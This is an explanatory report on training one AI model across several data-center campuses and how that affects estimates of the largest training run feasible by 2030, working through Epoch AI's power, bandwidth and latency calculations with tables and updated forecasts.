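# Training one AI model across several data-center campuses and the 2030 compute ceiling

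## What is multi-site training, and why does it bear on the 2030 compute ceiling?

Multi-site training means training one AI model simultaneously on several data-center campuses that a single developer owns or rents and has linked with dedicated optical fiber. A campus is a group of data-center buildings on one site, usually within about a kilometer of each other and sharing a power supply. Until recently, developers rarely needed a second campus, because a single data center held enough chips for even a large model. That has changed because of limits on the power available at one site. John Ketchum, the head of NextEra, the largest electric utility in the United States, has said that some sites could readily support one gigawatt (GW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, but that five would "take some work". *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an article by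 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, cites his remark alongside projections that training clusters will reach 10 GW by the end of the decade.

If one campus can draw only a few gigawatts, the compute ceiling, which is the largest training run judged technically feasible by a given year, depends on whether a run can grow by using several campuses. According to Epoch AI's August 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, one run could draw on 1 to 5 GW in 2030 on a single campus, or 2 to 45 GW if it could use sites across the United States.

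### From gigawatts to FLOP

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. The totals are so large that people write them in powers of ten: 5e28 means a 5 followed by 28 zeros. Four quantities multiply to give the total:

training FLOP = power × peak speed per watt × utilization × duration

Peak speed per watt depends on the chips. Utilization is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. It is below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. Epoch AI found utilization between 17 and 55 percent among well-known models.

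The same article calculates the compute for a 10 GW training run. A rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs (the type of chip that does most AI training) draws about 196 kilowatts, including cooling and other overhead, so 10 GW can power about 51,000 racks. Each rack has a peak speed of 3.6e17 FLOP per second, so the whole cluster has a peak of roughly 2e22 FLOP per second. At 30 percent utilization over 100 days, the run totals 5e28 FLOP.

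Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 older GPUs drawing 27 megawatts in total, and reached 4e25 FLOP in 72 days. The 10 GW run would use about 370 times as much power but perform 1,250 times as much computation (author's arithmetic). Most of the difference comes from newer chips and from arithmetic on shorter, 8-bit numbers. In its 2024 report, Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to provide a further doubling, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these gains would allow 24 times as much computation per watt of installed power as Llama 3.1 405B achieved. Runs can't get much longer than that, because a developer whose run lasts more than a year misses the better methods that appear in the meantime. Beyond these gains, a larger run needs more power.

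A second campus supplies more power but can lower utilization, because chips do no useful arithmetic while they wait for data from a distant site. Waiting GPUs still draw roughly 25 to 35 percent of their peak power, according to *PowerScale* (2026), a design for training across several power-limited sites. Using several campuses raises the compute ceiling only if the added power outweighs the lost utilization, which depends on what the sites must send each other and how often.

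### One training step, on one site and on two

A language model consists of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in successive layers. Training repeats a short procedure, the training step, many thousands of times. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) divides this step into four phases. In the forward pass, the model processes text that has been cut into words and word fragments, called tokens, and predicts each next token. The backward pass traces the errors back through the layers to produce the gradient, a list with one adjustment for each parameter. Because the chips cannot hold all the text for one step in memory, they process it in portions and add up the gradients. Finally, the software uses the total to adjust every parameter slightly, and the next step starts from the changed model.

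The text processed in one training step is called a batch. A batch typically contains one to ten million tokens. OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3, used batches of about 3.2 million tokens, roughly as much text as 26 copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy*.

Data parallelism splits each batch of text between sites, and every site holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own share. For example, two sites might train a toy model with two parameters, currently 5.0 and 2.0, on a batch of eight sentences, four at each site. The numbers are invented, and the signs are set so that adding an adjustment to a parameter reduces the error.

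| | Sentences | Summed adjustment, first parameter | Summed adjustment, second parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 4 | +8 | −4 |
| Site B | 4 | +4 | −12 |
| Both sites | 8 | +12 | −16 |

The bottom row shows the result of the all-reduce, the exchange in which all sites add up their gradients and each receives the total. Dividing that total by eight gives an average adjustment of +1.5 and −2.0 per sentence. If the software applies a tenth of that, both sites now hold the parameters 5.15 and 1.80. A single site processing all eight sentences would have reached the same values, because a sum does not depend on where the numbers are added. Without the exchange, site A would have moved to 5.2 and 1.9 and site B to 5.1 and 1.7, and after a few thousand steps the developer would have two different models.

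This training is synchronous, so every site waits for the combined gradient before it begins the next step. The sites can differ in size. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) explains that if campus A has 100,000 GPUs and campus B has 75,000, B takes about three-quarters as much of the batch as A so that both finish together, and the average weights each campus by its share. A single copy of the model can also span many chips. Each copy of Google's first Gemini model occupied a group of 4,096 chips, and data parallelism connected the groups, according to the technical notes *multicluster training*.

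The gradient has one entry per parameter, however much text is in the batch. Doubling the batch therefore doubles the computation between exchanges without enlarging the exchange itself, so very large batches suit slow links. But a batch is a sample, like an opinion poll's, and once it is large enough to determine the direction of the adjustment accurately, more text adds little. The critical batch size is the amount of data per step beyond which returns diminish sharply. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a study by engineers at Meta and Harvard, puts it at tens of millions of tokens for recent large models. For a given amount of training text, this sets a practical minimum on the number of steps, and therefore on how many times the sites must synchronize.

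### Which exchanges can cross long distances

Two properties of a link determine how long an exchange takes. Latency is the delay before a signal arrives. Most of it comes from distance, which adds about 5 microseconds per kilometer of ordinary fiber. Bandwidth is the amount of data the link can carry per second, measured here in terabits per second (Tbps) or petabits per second (Pbps, or 1,000 Tbps). Developers can add bandwidth by using more fibers. Latency is much harder to reduce, although hollow fiber, which carries light through an empty core instead of glass, would reduce it somewhat.

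A model with 100 billion parameters has a 200-gigabyte gradient if each entry takes two bytes. Sending that gradient once over a 1 Tbps link takes 1.6 seconds, and moving the sites from 10 to 1,000 kilometers apart adds only about 5 milliseconds (author's arithmetic). Bandwidth matters most for large, infrequent messages like this one, while latency matters most for small messages sent in quick succession.

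Of the ways to divide training among chips, only data parallelism produces large, infrequent exchanges of data. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer among several chips, which must combine their results before continuing. In a worked example with a small model on eight GPUs, Avesani and colleagues count one 50-megabyte exchange every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds during the backward pass. With data parallelism, the same model needs one 256-megabyte exchange per update. Across 1,000 kilometers, the signal alone would take 5 milliseconds, so with tensor parallelism the chips would spend most of their time idle (author's arithmetic).

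Pipeline parallelism falls in between. It gives different layers to different groups of chips, and each group passes its intermediate results to the next for every portion of the batch. *Many Processors, Still One Computer* (Liao, 2026), a paper from Huawei, finds that the more of the machine a split covers, the less often it has to synchronize. Li and colleagues describe how Meta follows this order in its largest runs, using data parallelism between buildings, pipeline parallelism between the zones of a building, and tensor parallelism only within a zone, where the network is fastest.

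Data parallelism is the natural first assumption for distant campuses, but a developer may do better with a pipeline for some models. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few to process any given token. Adding experts enlarges the gradient, so data parallelism has to send more data, while the intermediate results that a pipeline sends stay the same size. When Li and colleagues throttled the links between two clusters to a ratio of 1:16, a model with 128 experts trained 49 percent faster with a pipeline between the clusters than with data parallelism. For a conventional model at the same ratio, data parallelism was 28 percent faster. These tests used only 128 and 64 GPUs, but simulations of 8,000 GPUs also showed that slow links hurt mixture-of-experts models far more under data parallelism than with a pipeline.

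*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that frontier training is "inherently site-bound" because a budget of one millisecond per round trip confines a cluster to a radius of about 50 kilometers, whatever the bandwidth. That limit is reasonable for tensor parallelism, but it does not apply to an exchange that happens once per step, since a step lasts nearly five seconds in Epoch AI's 10 GW example.

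### Four scales of separation

"Several data centers" can mean two neighboring buildings or two at opposite ends of a continent, so the table separates four cases. The distances for a campus and a region follow Patel and colleagues. The delays over fiber are this report's own calculations, at 5 microseconds per kilometer. The figure for the public internet is Epoch AI's assumption for an ordinary business connection.

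| Scale | Distance | One-way delay | Control of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings on one campus | under 1 km | under 5 microseconds | one developer |
| Campuses in one region | up to about 100 km | up to 0.5 milliseconds | one developer |
| Campuses in different regions | hundreds to thousands of km | about 1 to 25 milliseconds | one developer |
| Volunteers' machines on the public internet | worldwide | about 100 milliseconds | many owners |

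Training one model across several buildings on a campus is already routine. A cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs "inevitably spans" several buildings, according to Meta's paper *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). But those buildings share a power supply, so adding another does not raise the limit on how much power the campus can draw.

Campuses in the same region begin to ease that limit. Google has three sites about 15 miles apart around Omaha and Council Bluffs, on the Nebraska-Iowa border, and a fourth some 50 miles away in Lincoln. Campuses in different regions ease it more because they can draw on separate electricity grids, but data takes longer to travel between them, and they need many more kilometers of long-haul fiber, which requires amplifiers along the route. The 2030 ceiling depends on these regional and long-distance networks.

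Volunteer computing differs from large-scale training in a company's own facilities. *Agora* (2026), which describes a system for training over the internet, notes that in-house training relies on fast links of known layout, uniform chips and a stable pool of hardware under one operator. A project open to anyone can count on none of these. Slow links alone are a severe handicap. Epoch AI calculates that a site with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send the gradient of a model with at most 560 million parameters within a second, and frontier models are thousands of times larger.

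The terms for multi-site training are unsettled. "Distributed training" once meant training on more than one GPU, which now describes every large model. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, propose using "distributed" for training at several sites under one coordinator and "decentralised" for training on machines that a community contributes without central control. Not all writers follow this distinction. Epoch AI calls its 10 GW network "decentralized" although a single company would run it, and *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026), which has "decentralized paradigm" in its subtitle, reports a model trained on four machines with eight GPUs each. Network engineers such as Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleAcross*, write of "geo-distributed" training. The chip maker NVIDIA sells equipment for "scale-across" networking,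 and the trade press has since adopted the term, as in Shilov (2026), *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*.

Below, "multi-site training" means one developer training one model on several campuses, whether in one region or several. Except in titles and quotations, "decentralized" refers only to training on machines that many independent owners contribute.

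## How much did the 2024 estimate gain from allowing several campuses?

In its August 2024 report, Epoch AI projected that by 2030 one campus could support a training run of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP, and that campuses spread across the United States could support one of 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP. Allowing several campuses doubled the low end and raised the high end nearly sevenfold (author's arithmetic). Both ranges are 80 percent confidence intervals.

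The range for one campus is based on individual sites and power plants, while the range for several campuses is based on one company's estimated share of total US data-center power.

### The limit on one campus

Amazon had already signed a contract near the low end of the 1 to 5 GW range, for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania campus, although two utilities were trying to limit it to 300 MW. The high end came from press reports that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a campus, Stargate, that might need as much as 5 GW by 2030.

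Epoch AI then considered whether a campus could be even larger. At least 27 US power plants can generate more than 2.5 GW, but their owners have probably sold much of the output under long-term contracts. Epoch AI found only two plants above 3 GW built since 2000, and the more recent took about five years to build. A larger campus would therefore have to draw on the regional grid. Northern Virginia, the country's biggest data-center hub, had nearly 300 data centers with a combined capacity of about 5 GW, which Epoch AI expected to reach about 10 GW by 2030. A single 10 GW campus would need as much power as all of the region's data centers in 2030, so Epoch AI thought it unlikely that any campus would exceed 10 GW.

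The 2024 estimate spans a factor of 5 in power and a factor of 30 in FLOP. The FLOP range is wider because it also includes run lengths from two to nine months and uncertainty about how efficient the chips would be.

### The limit on several campuses

US data centers consumed about 20 GW on average in 2024, but they rarely run at full capacity. Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia, put average demand at 60 percent of capacity, and other experts told Epoch AI it was 40 to 50 percent. Those percentages imply a total capacity of 33 to 50 GW, and Epoch AI settled on 40 GW. Several forecasts from utilities and analysts put growth at about 15 percent a year, which would bring capacity to roughly 90 GW in 2030.

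Most of the existing capacity served ordinary internet services and cloud computing. AI data centers accounted for about 3 GW at the end of 2023, which left 37 GW for everything else. If those other uses grew by 8 percent a year, they would need about 60 GW in 2030. AI would get the remaining 30 GW, ten times what it had in 2023.

Several companies would share those 30 GW. Google held the largest stock of AI chips, about 33 percent of the total at a best guess, and the 2024 estimate assumes that the leading company would have the same share of the power. It also assumes that this company would give 80 percent of its power to the training run, based on a rule of thumb. If a company uses as much computation to serve last year's models as it used to train them, and its training computation grows fourfold each year, then four-fifths of its computation goes to training new models.

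The central estimate is therefore:

(90 GW − 60 GW) × 33% × 80% ≈ 8 GW

The full range is 2 to 45 GW. Much of that spread arises because AI's share is what remains after subtracting other uses from total data-center capacity, so a modest change in total growth has a large effect on the remainder. The table below shows this by varying the growth of US data-center capacity and the percentage of AI power that goes to a single run, both across the ranges that Epoch AI considered plausible. Other uses stay at 60 GW (author's arithmetic).

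| Growth per year | US capacity in 2030 | Left for AI | Run using 16% | Run using 26% | Run using 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71 GW | 11 GW | 2 GW | 3 GW | 4 GW |
| 15% | 90 GW | 30 GW | 5 GW | 8 GW | 12 GW |
| 30% | 193 GW | 133 GW | 21 GW | 35 GW | 53 GW |

Raising growth from 15 to 30 percent roughly doubles total capacity but more than quadruples the power left for AI. The company's share matters less, since its highest value allows a run only 2.5 times as large as its lowest. The published range stops at 45 GW rather than 53 because the simulation behind it draws each input at random and rarely draws several extremes at once.

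Allowing several campuses also changes what sets the limit. Nearby power plants and transmission lines limit how large a single campus can grow. With several campuses, the limit is instead the country's total AI power multiplied by the share that one company can put into a run. If a rival buys a larger share of the nation's AI chips, for example, the multi-site limit falls, even though the largest campus can still get as much power as before.

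The number of sites does not appear in the calculation either. The 8 GW could come from two campuses of 4 GW or from eighty data centers of 100 MW, and the eighty would be much harder to connect and keep synchronized.

Epoch AI limited its 45 GW estimate to the growth that utilities and independent analysts were forecasting, so it is not a physical maximum. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, and Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 power would cost about 40 percent as much as the chips it ran. A developer willing to pay for new power stations could therefore exceed 45 GW if it planned three to five years ahead. The main obstacle would be the grid, because transmission lines take about ten years to complete and new plants were waiting an average of five years for a connection.

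### Why the two ranges overlap

The multi-site range starts at 2 GW, below the 5 GW that Epoch AI thought possible on one campus, even though a company that can use several campuses can also choose to use only one. The ranges overlap because the two estimates describe different uncertainties. The 2 GW figure assumes that US data centers grow slowly and the leading company has a small share of AI power, while the 5 GW figure assumes that a project like Stargate goes ahead at full size, which the national calculation does not require.

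The 2024 model removes the inconsistency when it combines the estimates. It generates many possible versions of 2030 and, for each, calculates the largest training run allowed by three limits: the power of all the company's sites, the bandwidth between them, and the capacity of one campus. A multi-site run needs both power and bandwidth, so the model takes the smaller of the first two results. It then keeps the larger of that and the single-campus result, since a developer would choose whichever option allowed the bigger run. The numbers in these three examples are invented.

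| Version of 2030 | Power of all sites allows | Bandwidth allows | One campus allows | Largest feasible run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow national growth, one huge campus | 3e28 | 5e29 | 2e29 | 2e29, on one campus |
| Fast national growth | 1e30 | 3e30 | 1e29 | 1e30, on several campuses |
| Fast national growth, weak links | 1e30 | 4e29 | 1e29 | 4e29, on several campuses |

The top row shows the case that looks contradictory when the two ranges are compared. The model makes this case less common by linking the inputs, so that versions with fast national growth also tend to have larger campuses. Bandwidth mattered less than power in the 2024 estimate because the links were expected to allow runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP. The combined range was 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP, the same as the multi-site range.

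### What the headline run needs

The 2024 report's main conclusion was that a run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and six more years at that pace would already lead to a run of that size, 5,000 times as large as Llama 3.1 405B's. With the expected 24-fold gain in computation per watt, it would need only about 200 times as much power as Llama's run, or roughly 6 GW. Epoch AI also calculated that a 5 GW campus could reach 2e29 FLOP in a little over 300 days.

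The headline figure of 2e29 FLOP therefore barely depends on multi-site training, provided that one campus reaches 5 GW and the developer accepts a long training run. Both conditions are demanding, because 5 GW is the top of the single-campus range and most large runs at the time lasted about 100 days or less. In 100 days, the same campus would reach about 7e28 FLOP, roughly a third of the headline figure. Reaching 2e29 FLOP would take about 14 GW in 100 days or about 7 GW in 200 days (author's arithmetic).

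A 200-day training run now looks more realistic than a 300-day one. In *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI expected run lengths to grow by only 10 to 20 percent a year, because competition pushes developers to release models quickly. At 15 percent, runs would last about 200 days by 2030. The headline run would then need more power than a 5 GW campus could supply, but two campuses of 3.5 GW would be enough. For a run of this size, a second campus mainly saves time or makes up for a first campus that turns out smaller than planned. That could easily happen, because the largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks will have only about 2.3 GW for its computing hardware when it is complete in 2028 (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026).

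Runs well above 3e29 FLOP exceed the single-campus range altogether. The 45 GW at the top of the multi-site range would power nine 5 GW campuses, and is more than four times the 2024 estimate's projection for all of Northern Virginia's data centers. Almost all of what the estimate gained from multi-site training lies in this upper part of the range, where chip supply might limit a run before power did.

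### Which inputs are out of date

The figures above are projections from 2024, and forecasts of US data-center capacity have risen sharply since then. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison because it also estimates capacity from average consumption. It assumes that data centers use about half of the grid capacity they request, which implies about 44 GW of US capacity in 2024 (author's arithmetic), close to the earlier report's 40 GW. But it projects growth of 22 percent a year instead of 15, which brings the total to 148 GW in 2030 instead of 90.

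Other forecasters have also raised their numbers. *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), from the energy research firm BloombergNEF, gives 118 GW for 2030, up 52 percent from the firm's forecast seven months earlier. S&P Global expects data centers, including cryptocurrency mining, to need about 183 GW from the grid in 2030. The 2024 report drew partly on a Goldman Sachs projection equivalent to an average demand of about 46 GW in 2030. Goldman Sachs now expects demand to reach 66 GW in 2027.

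Some of this capacity may arrive late. Companies that have never built a data center are developing 52 of the 100 largest US projects, according to BloombergNEF. The US grid has also never connected more than about 10 GW of new data centers in one year. Growing from 44 to 118 GW in six years would require more than 12 GW a year (author's arithmetic), so developers would have to generate some of the power on site.

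Forecasts of AI's share of the total have risen too. In the 2024 calculation, AI had a third of US capacity in 2030. Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to use 55 percent of all data-center electricity by then, not counting the power to cool them. BloombergNEF expects AI to take more than half of capacity, which would be about 60 GW in 2030 (author's arithmetic), and EPRI considers more than 50 GW possible. Both capacity figures are well above the original 30 GW.

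AI data centers have already outgrown the 2024 projection. It implied US growth of 47 percent a year, from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 6.5 GW at the end of 2025 (author's arithmetic). Epoch AI has since estimated that running every AI chip sold worldwide through 2025 at full power would take about 30 GW. The US share is uncertain. EPRI assumes half but cites a survey of large AI clusters that found 75 percent, and BloombergNEF expects 64 percent in 2033, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reports. A share of half to three-quarters would put the US figure at 15 to 22 GW (author's arithmetic), although some of the chips had not yet been installed. EPRI's own estimate for 2025 was only 5 GW, but it relied on data from 2024 and early 2025.

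The assumptions about the leading company have moved in the other direction. Google still owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But it rents much of that to cloud customers or uses it for other products, so its AI lab, Google DeepMind, probably gets slightly less than half of Google's total. OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Its share of US power could be higher. If all its chips were in the United States and the country had half of the world's AI compute, OpenAI would have 20 to 30 percent of the US total (author's arithmetic), not far below the 33 percent in the 2024 report.

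The assumption that 80 percent of a company's power would go to one run is harder to reconcile with later evidence. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs that produce models took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The share was 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

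These are percentages of spending over a whole year, while the 80 percent applies only during the run. A company that devoted 80 percent of its chips to one run for 100 days would use 22 percent of its annual chip time on it. Over 300 days, the run would use 66 percent (author's arithmetic), leaving little for experiments or users. Smith and colleagues assume that training by all companies combined will use about 20 percent of US AI server power in 2030, whereas the 2024 estimate gave 26 percent to a single run. A developer could still choose to concentrate its chips, so this is evidence more about what companies are likely to do than about what is technically feasible.

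The changes partly cancel out. With 60 GW for AI and the original percentages, the central multi-site estimate would double to about 16 GW. If the developer also had an eighth of US AI power instead of a third, the estimate would fall to about 6 GW (author's arithmetic). But the leading developers' shares may not stay that low. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027, while in the 2024 calculation, the leading company had only 10 GW in total by 2030.

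## How long does it take to synchronize distant campuses?

With data parallelism, distant campuses wait for each other once per training step, during the all-reduce. Epoch AI calculated this wait for its 2024 estimate and concluded that distance and bandwidth would restrict a 2030 run much less than power would. That conclusion depends heavily on batch size, the amount of text each step can process. With batches of about a billion tokens, the wait takes up a few percent of the run. With batches of 63 million tokens, the size DeepSeek-V3 used, chips in the 10 GW example could be idle more than 40 percent of the time (author's arithmetic).

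### The time for one all-reduce

The 2024 calculation places the data centers on a ring, each linked to two neighbors. Each site splits its gradient into as many pieces as there are sites. It sends one piece to the next site, which adds its own values for that piece and forwards the sum. After one trip around the ring, each site holds the complete total for one piece. A second trip sends those totals to all the other sites.

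On each trip a site sends almost its whole gradient, so each link carries just under twice the gradient per step. For a model with N parameters, 8 bits per gradient entry and a link of F bits per second:

time per all-reduce = 2 × 8N / F + 2 × latency

Latency here is the time a signal takes to go once around the ring. The number of sites barely affects the first term. Each link carries 1.9 times the gradient with 23 sites but carries it just once with two, so the formula overstates the transfer between two campuses by a factor of two (author's arithmetic).

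In Epoch AI's example, a model with 16 trillion parameters is synchronized over a link of 51.2 Tbps, the capacity of a single high-end network switch in 2024. The transfer takes about 5 seconds. An 11,000 km ring, long enough to connect all the main US data-center hubs, adds 0.11 seconds.

### What latency and bandwidth each allow

With unlimited bandwidth, each step would still take 110 milliseconds because of latency, so a 300-day run could fit about 240 million steps. The 2024 estimate assumes 60 million tokens per step, rumored to be the largest batch used for GPT-4, for a total of 1.4e16 tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule of thumb, named after a 2022 DeepMind model, training uses computation most efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter, and by another rule of thumb it takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The largest run that latency permits is therefore about 6e31 FLOP, 30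 times the top of the multi-site range.

Bandwidth is the tighter limit. Epoch AI solves for it numerically, but without the latency term the answer has a simple form (author's derivation):

- steps = duration × F / 16N
- tokens = steps × batch = 20N, so N² = duration × F × batch / 320
- FLOP = 6 × N × 20N = 120N² = 3/8 × duration × F × batch

For a 300-day run with 51.2 Tbps of bandwidth and a batch of 60 million tokens, this gives 3e28 FLOP, the same as the published figure. Doubling any one of these three inputs doubles the limit.

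Epoch AI expected links between data centers to reach 4 to 20 Pbps by 2030, with 8 to 32 faster switches serving each pair. At those speeds, the formula gives a limit of 2e30 to 1e31 FLOP for a 300-day run, a narrower range than the published 3e29 to 2e31. Much of the difference at the low end comes from run length, since the 2024 model includes runs as short as two months. A two-month run at 4 Pbps would be limited to 5e29 FLOP (author's arithmetic).

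### Leaving time to compute

Under these limits, the campuses could be exchanging gradients for all 300 days of a 300-day run. The chips would then have to do all their arithmetic during the exchanges.

Synchronous training allows some of this overlap. The backward pass starts at the model's last layer, so a site can send that layer's gradient while its chips work on earlier layers. But a site normally adds up the gradients from many portions of text before it sends anything, so sending can overlap only with the backward pass of the final portion. The next step cannot start until the totals arrive. Overlapping all of the communication with computation would mean applying gradients one or more steps late, which changes the training method.

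A stricter test limits communication to 5 percent of the run and assumes that it never overlaps with computation. This lowers the bandwidth limit by a factor of 20 and the latency limit by a factor of 400, from 6e31 to 1.5e29 FLOP. The latency limit falls further because fewer steps mean fewer tokens and a smaller model to match the token count. The table applies both terms of the formula to a 300-day run on the 11,000 km ring (author's arithmetic).

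| Time for communication | Batch | Limit at 4 Pbps | Limit at 20 Pbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole run | 60 million tokens | 2e30 | 8e30 |
| 5 percent of the run | 60 million tokens | 5e28 | 1e29 |
| 5 percent of the run | 1.1 billion tokens | 2e30 | 7e30 |

In the middle row, a network spanning the country supports a smaller run than 3e29 FLOP, the top of the single-campus range. The bottom row uses the batch size from Epoch AI's later article on a 10 GW run, which brings the limit almost back to its original value. So the published limits hold under the stricter test only if batches can be about 18 times as large as the 2024 estimate assumed.

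### The 23-site design

The later article applies the stricter test to a specific network. Epoch AI picked 23 gas power plants with spare capacity in the eastern United States, from Illinois to Georgia, and imagined a data center beside each, joined by a 4,800 km ring of fiber. The model is a mixture of experts with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token. It trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, far more per active parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Epoch AI chose this ratio because developers often train smaller models for longer to make them cheaper to use.

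With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run takes 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, each step can take 4.8 seconds, and the 5 percent allowance limits the exchange to about 240 milliseconds of that.

This design sends data around the ring in both directions at once, so each link carries the gradient once in each direction instead of twice in one direction, but each gradient entry takes 16 bits instead of 8. The two changes cancel, so the transfer still takes 16N/F seconds, while the latency counts only once. At 6 Pbps, the transfer takes about 190 milliseconds and the signal delay adds 24 milliseconds. Switches add 28 microseconds per site, and resending damaged data adds about a millisecond. The total is within the allowance, and the network would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centers.

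The next table shows the effect of changing one design feature at a time while keeping computing speed and total FLOP fixed (author's arithmetic). The last column gives waiting time as a percentage of computing time, assuming the two do not overlap.

| Change | Exchange | Computation per step | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 216 ms | 4.8 s | 4.5% |
| Batch of 550 million tokens | 216 ms | 2.4 s | 9% |
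| Batch of 63 million tokens | 216 ms | 0.27 s | 79% |
| 8-bit gradient entries | 120 ms | 4.8 s | 2.5% |
| Twice as many parameters, same number active | 408 ms | 4.8 s | 9% |
| Twice as many parameters, twice as many active, half the tokens | 408 ms | 9.5 s | 4% |
| Conventional model with 4 trillion parameters | 35 ms | 4.8 s | 0.7% |
| Ring twice as long | 240 ms | 4.8 s | 5% |

Halving the batch increases synchronization time relative to computing time about as much as doubling the number of inactive parameters. The batch matters most because it is the least certain input. It could plausibly be 17 times smaller than in the design, whereas the choice between 8 and 16 bits changes the transfer by a factor of two. Model size hardly matters if the share of active parameters stays the same, because a larger model takes longer to send but also gives the chips more work per token. Distance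 has the smallest effect, except for the conventional model, whose gradient is so small that most of its 35-millisecond synchronization time is signal delay.

The same reasoning gives a formula for the transfer time as a share of the computing time (author's derivation):

transfer share = 8/3 × (total parameters / active parameters) × computing speed / (bandwidth × batch)

Computing speed here means the FLOP per second the cluster actually achieves. A faster cluster finishes each step sooner, so it has less time to overlap the same exchange with computation. This matters for the ceiling because the 23-site run is only 5e28 FLOP. The table below extends the design to larger runs (author's arithmetic). It keeps the ring, the proportion of active parameters and the ratio of tokens to parameters the same, and it increases batch size at the rate Epoch AI takes from published experiments.

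| Run | Length | Parameters | Batch | Step | Waiting at 6 Pbps | Waiting at 20 Pbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5e28 FLOP | 100 days | 72 trillion | 1.1 billion | 4.8 s | 4.5% | 2% |
| 2e29 FLOP | 200 days | 147 trillion | 1.5 billion | 6.5 s | 6% | 2% |
| 2e30 FLOP | 300 days | 465 trillion | 2.6 billion | 5.2 s | 24% | 8% |

A run of 2e29 FLOP, the 2024 report's headline figure, would spend little more time on synchronization than the original design. At the top of the multi-site range, synchronizing over a 6 Pbps network would make the run about a quarter longer. That delay is modest compared with the extra power that the additional campuses supply, but it means that network bandwidth has to increase with the size of the run.

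### Is latency a serious obstacle?

Patel and colleagues were less optimistic in 2024. They put the round trip between the US coasts at 43.2 milliseconds, excluding equipment delays, and wrote that it "would be hard to overcome for standard synchronous training". Most of the cost of a fiber route is permits and digging, so extra bandwidth is cheap once a trench is open. They therefore expected latency to be the lasting limit, and distant campuses to exchange updates less often than neighboring ones.

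Nobody disputes the length of the delay, only how much it matters, and that depends on the length of a training step. A delay of 43 milliseconds is less than 1 percent of a 4.8-second step but 16 percent of a 0.27-second step. It exceeds a 5 percent allowance whenever the computation takes less than about 0.9 seconds (author's arithmetic). Epoch AI's 2024 calculation used 110 milliseconds, more than twice as much, and still treated latency as a minor concern.

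Patel and colleagues base their argument partly on Amdahl's law, the rule that adding processors to a job brings diminishing returns when part of the job cannot be divided. If a developer doubles the number of chips and keeps the batch the same size, the computation takes half as long, but the signal takes just as long to cross the country. Latency then eventually becomes the obstacle that Patel and colleagues describe. Epoch AI's design avoids this by enlarging the batch, so the added chips process additional text.

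For the next few years, bandwidth looks like a larger problem than latency, even on Patel and colleagues' figures. They expected about 5 Pbps between campuses in one region and 1 Pbps between regions. They calculated that an exchange for a model with 100 trillion parameters at four bytes each would take 0.64 seconds at 5 Pbps. At 1 Pbps it would take 3.2 seconds, more than 70 times the coast-to-coast round trip (author's arithmetic).

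### A simulation of two data centers

The most detailed test of distance so far gives a much more pessimistic result. In *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) simulated data-parallel training across two data centers between 0.3 and 1,000 km apart. They work at Corning, which makes optical fiber, and wanted to compare ordinary fiber with hollow-core fiber, in which light travels about 50 percent faster.

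The researchers modeled two versions of GPT-3, with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, on up to 8,192 Nvidia GPUs. Some simulations used A100 chips and others used the newer H100, which has about three times the peak speed. The simulation treats each data center as one large machine to isolate the effect of the long-distance link between them. That link carries 100 gigabytes per second (0.8 Tbps) and has no other traffic.

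When two clusters were less than 10 km apart, nearly all the communication could overlap with computation. At 1,000 km of ordinary fiber, training the larger model on H100s took about 26 times as long as at 0.3 km. Hollow-core fiber reduced that to about 17 times. On A100s, the slowdown with ordinary fiber was only about fourfold, because slower chips spend longer computing, so more of the delay overlaps with computation. Papavasileiou and colleagues conclude that the best separation for two clusters is 10 to 100 km.

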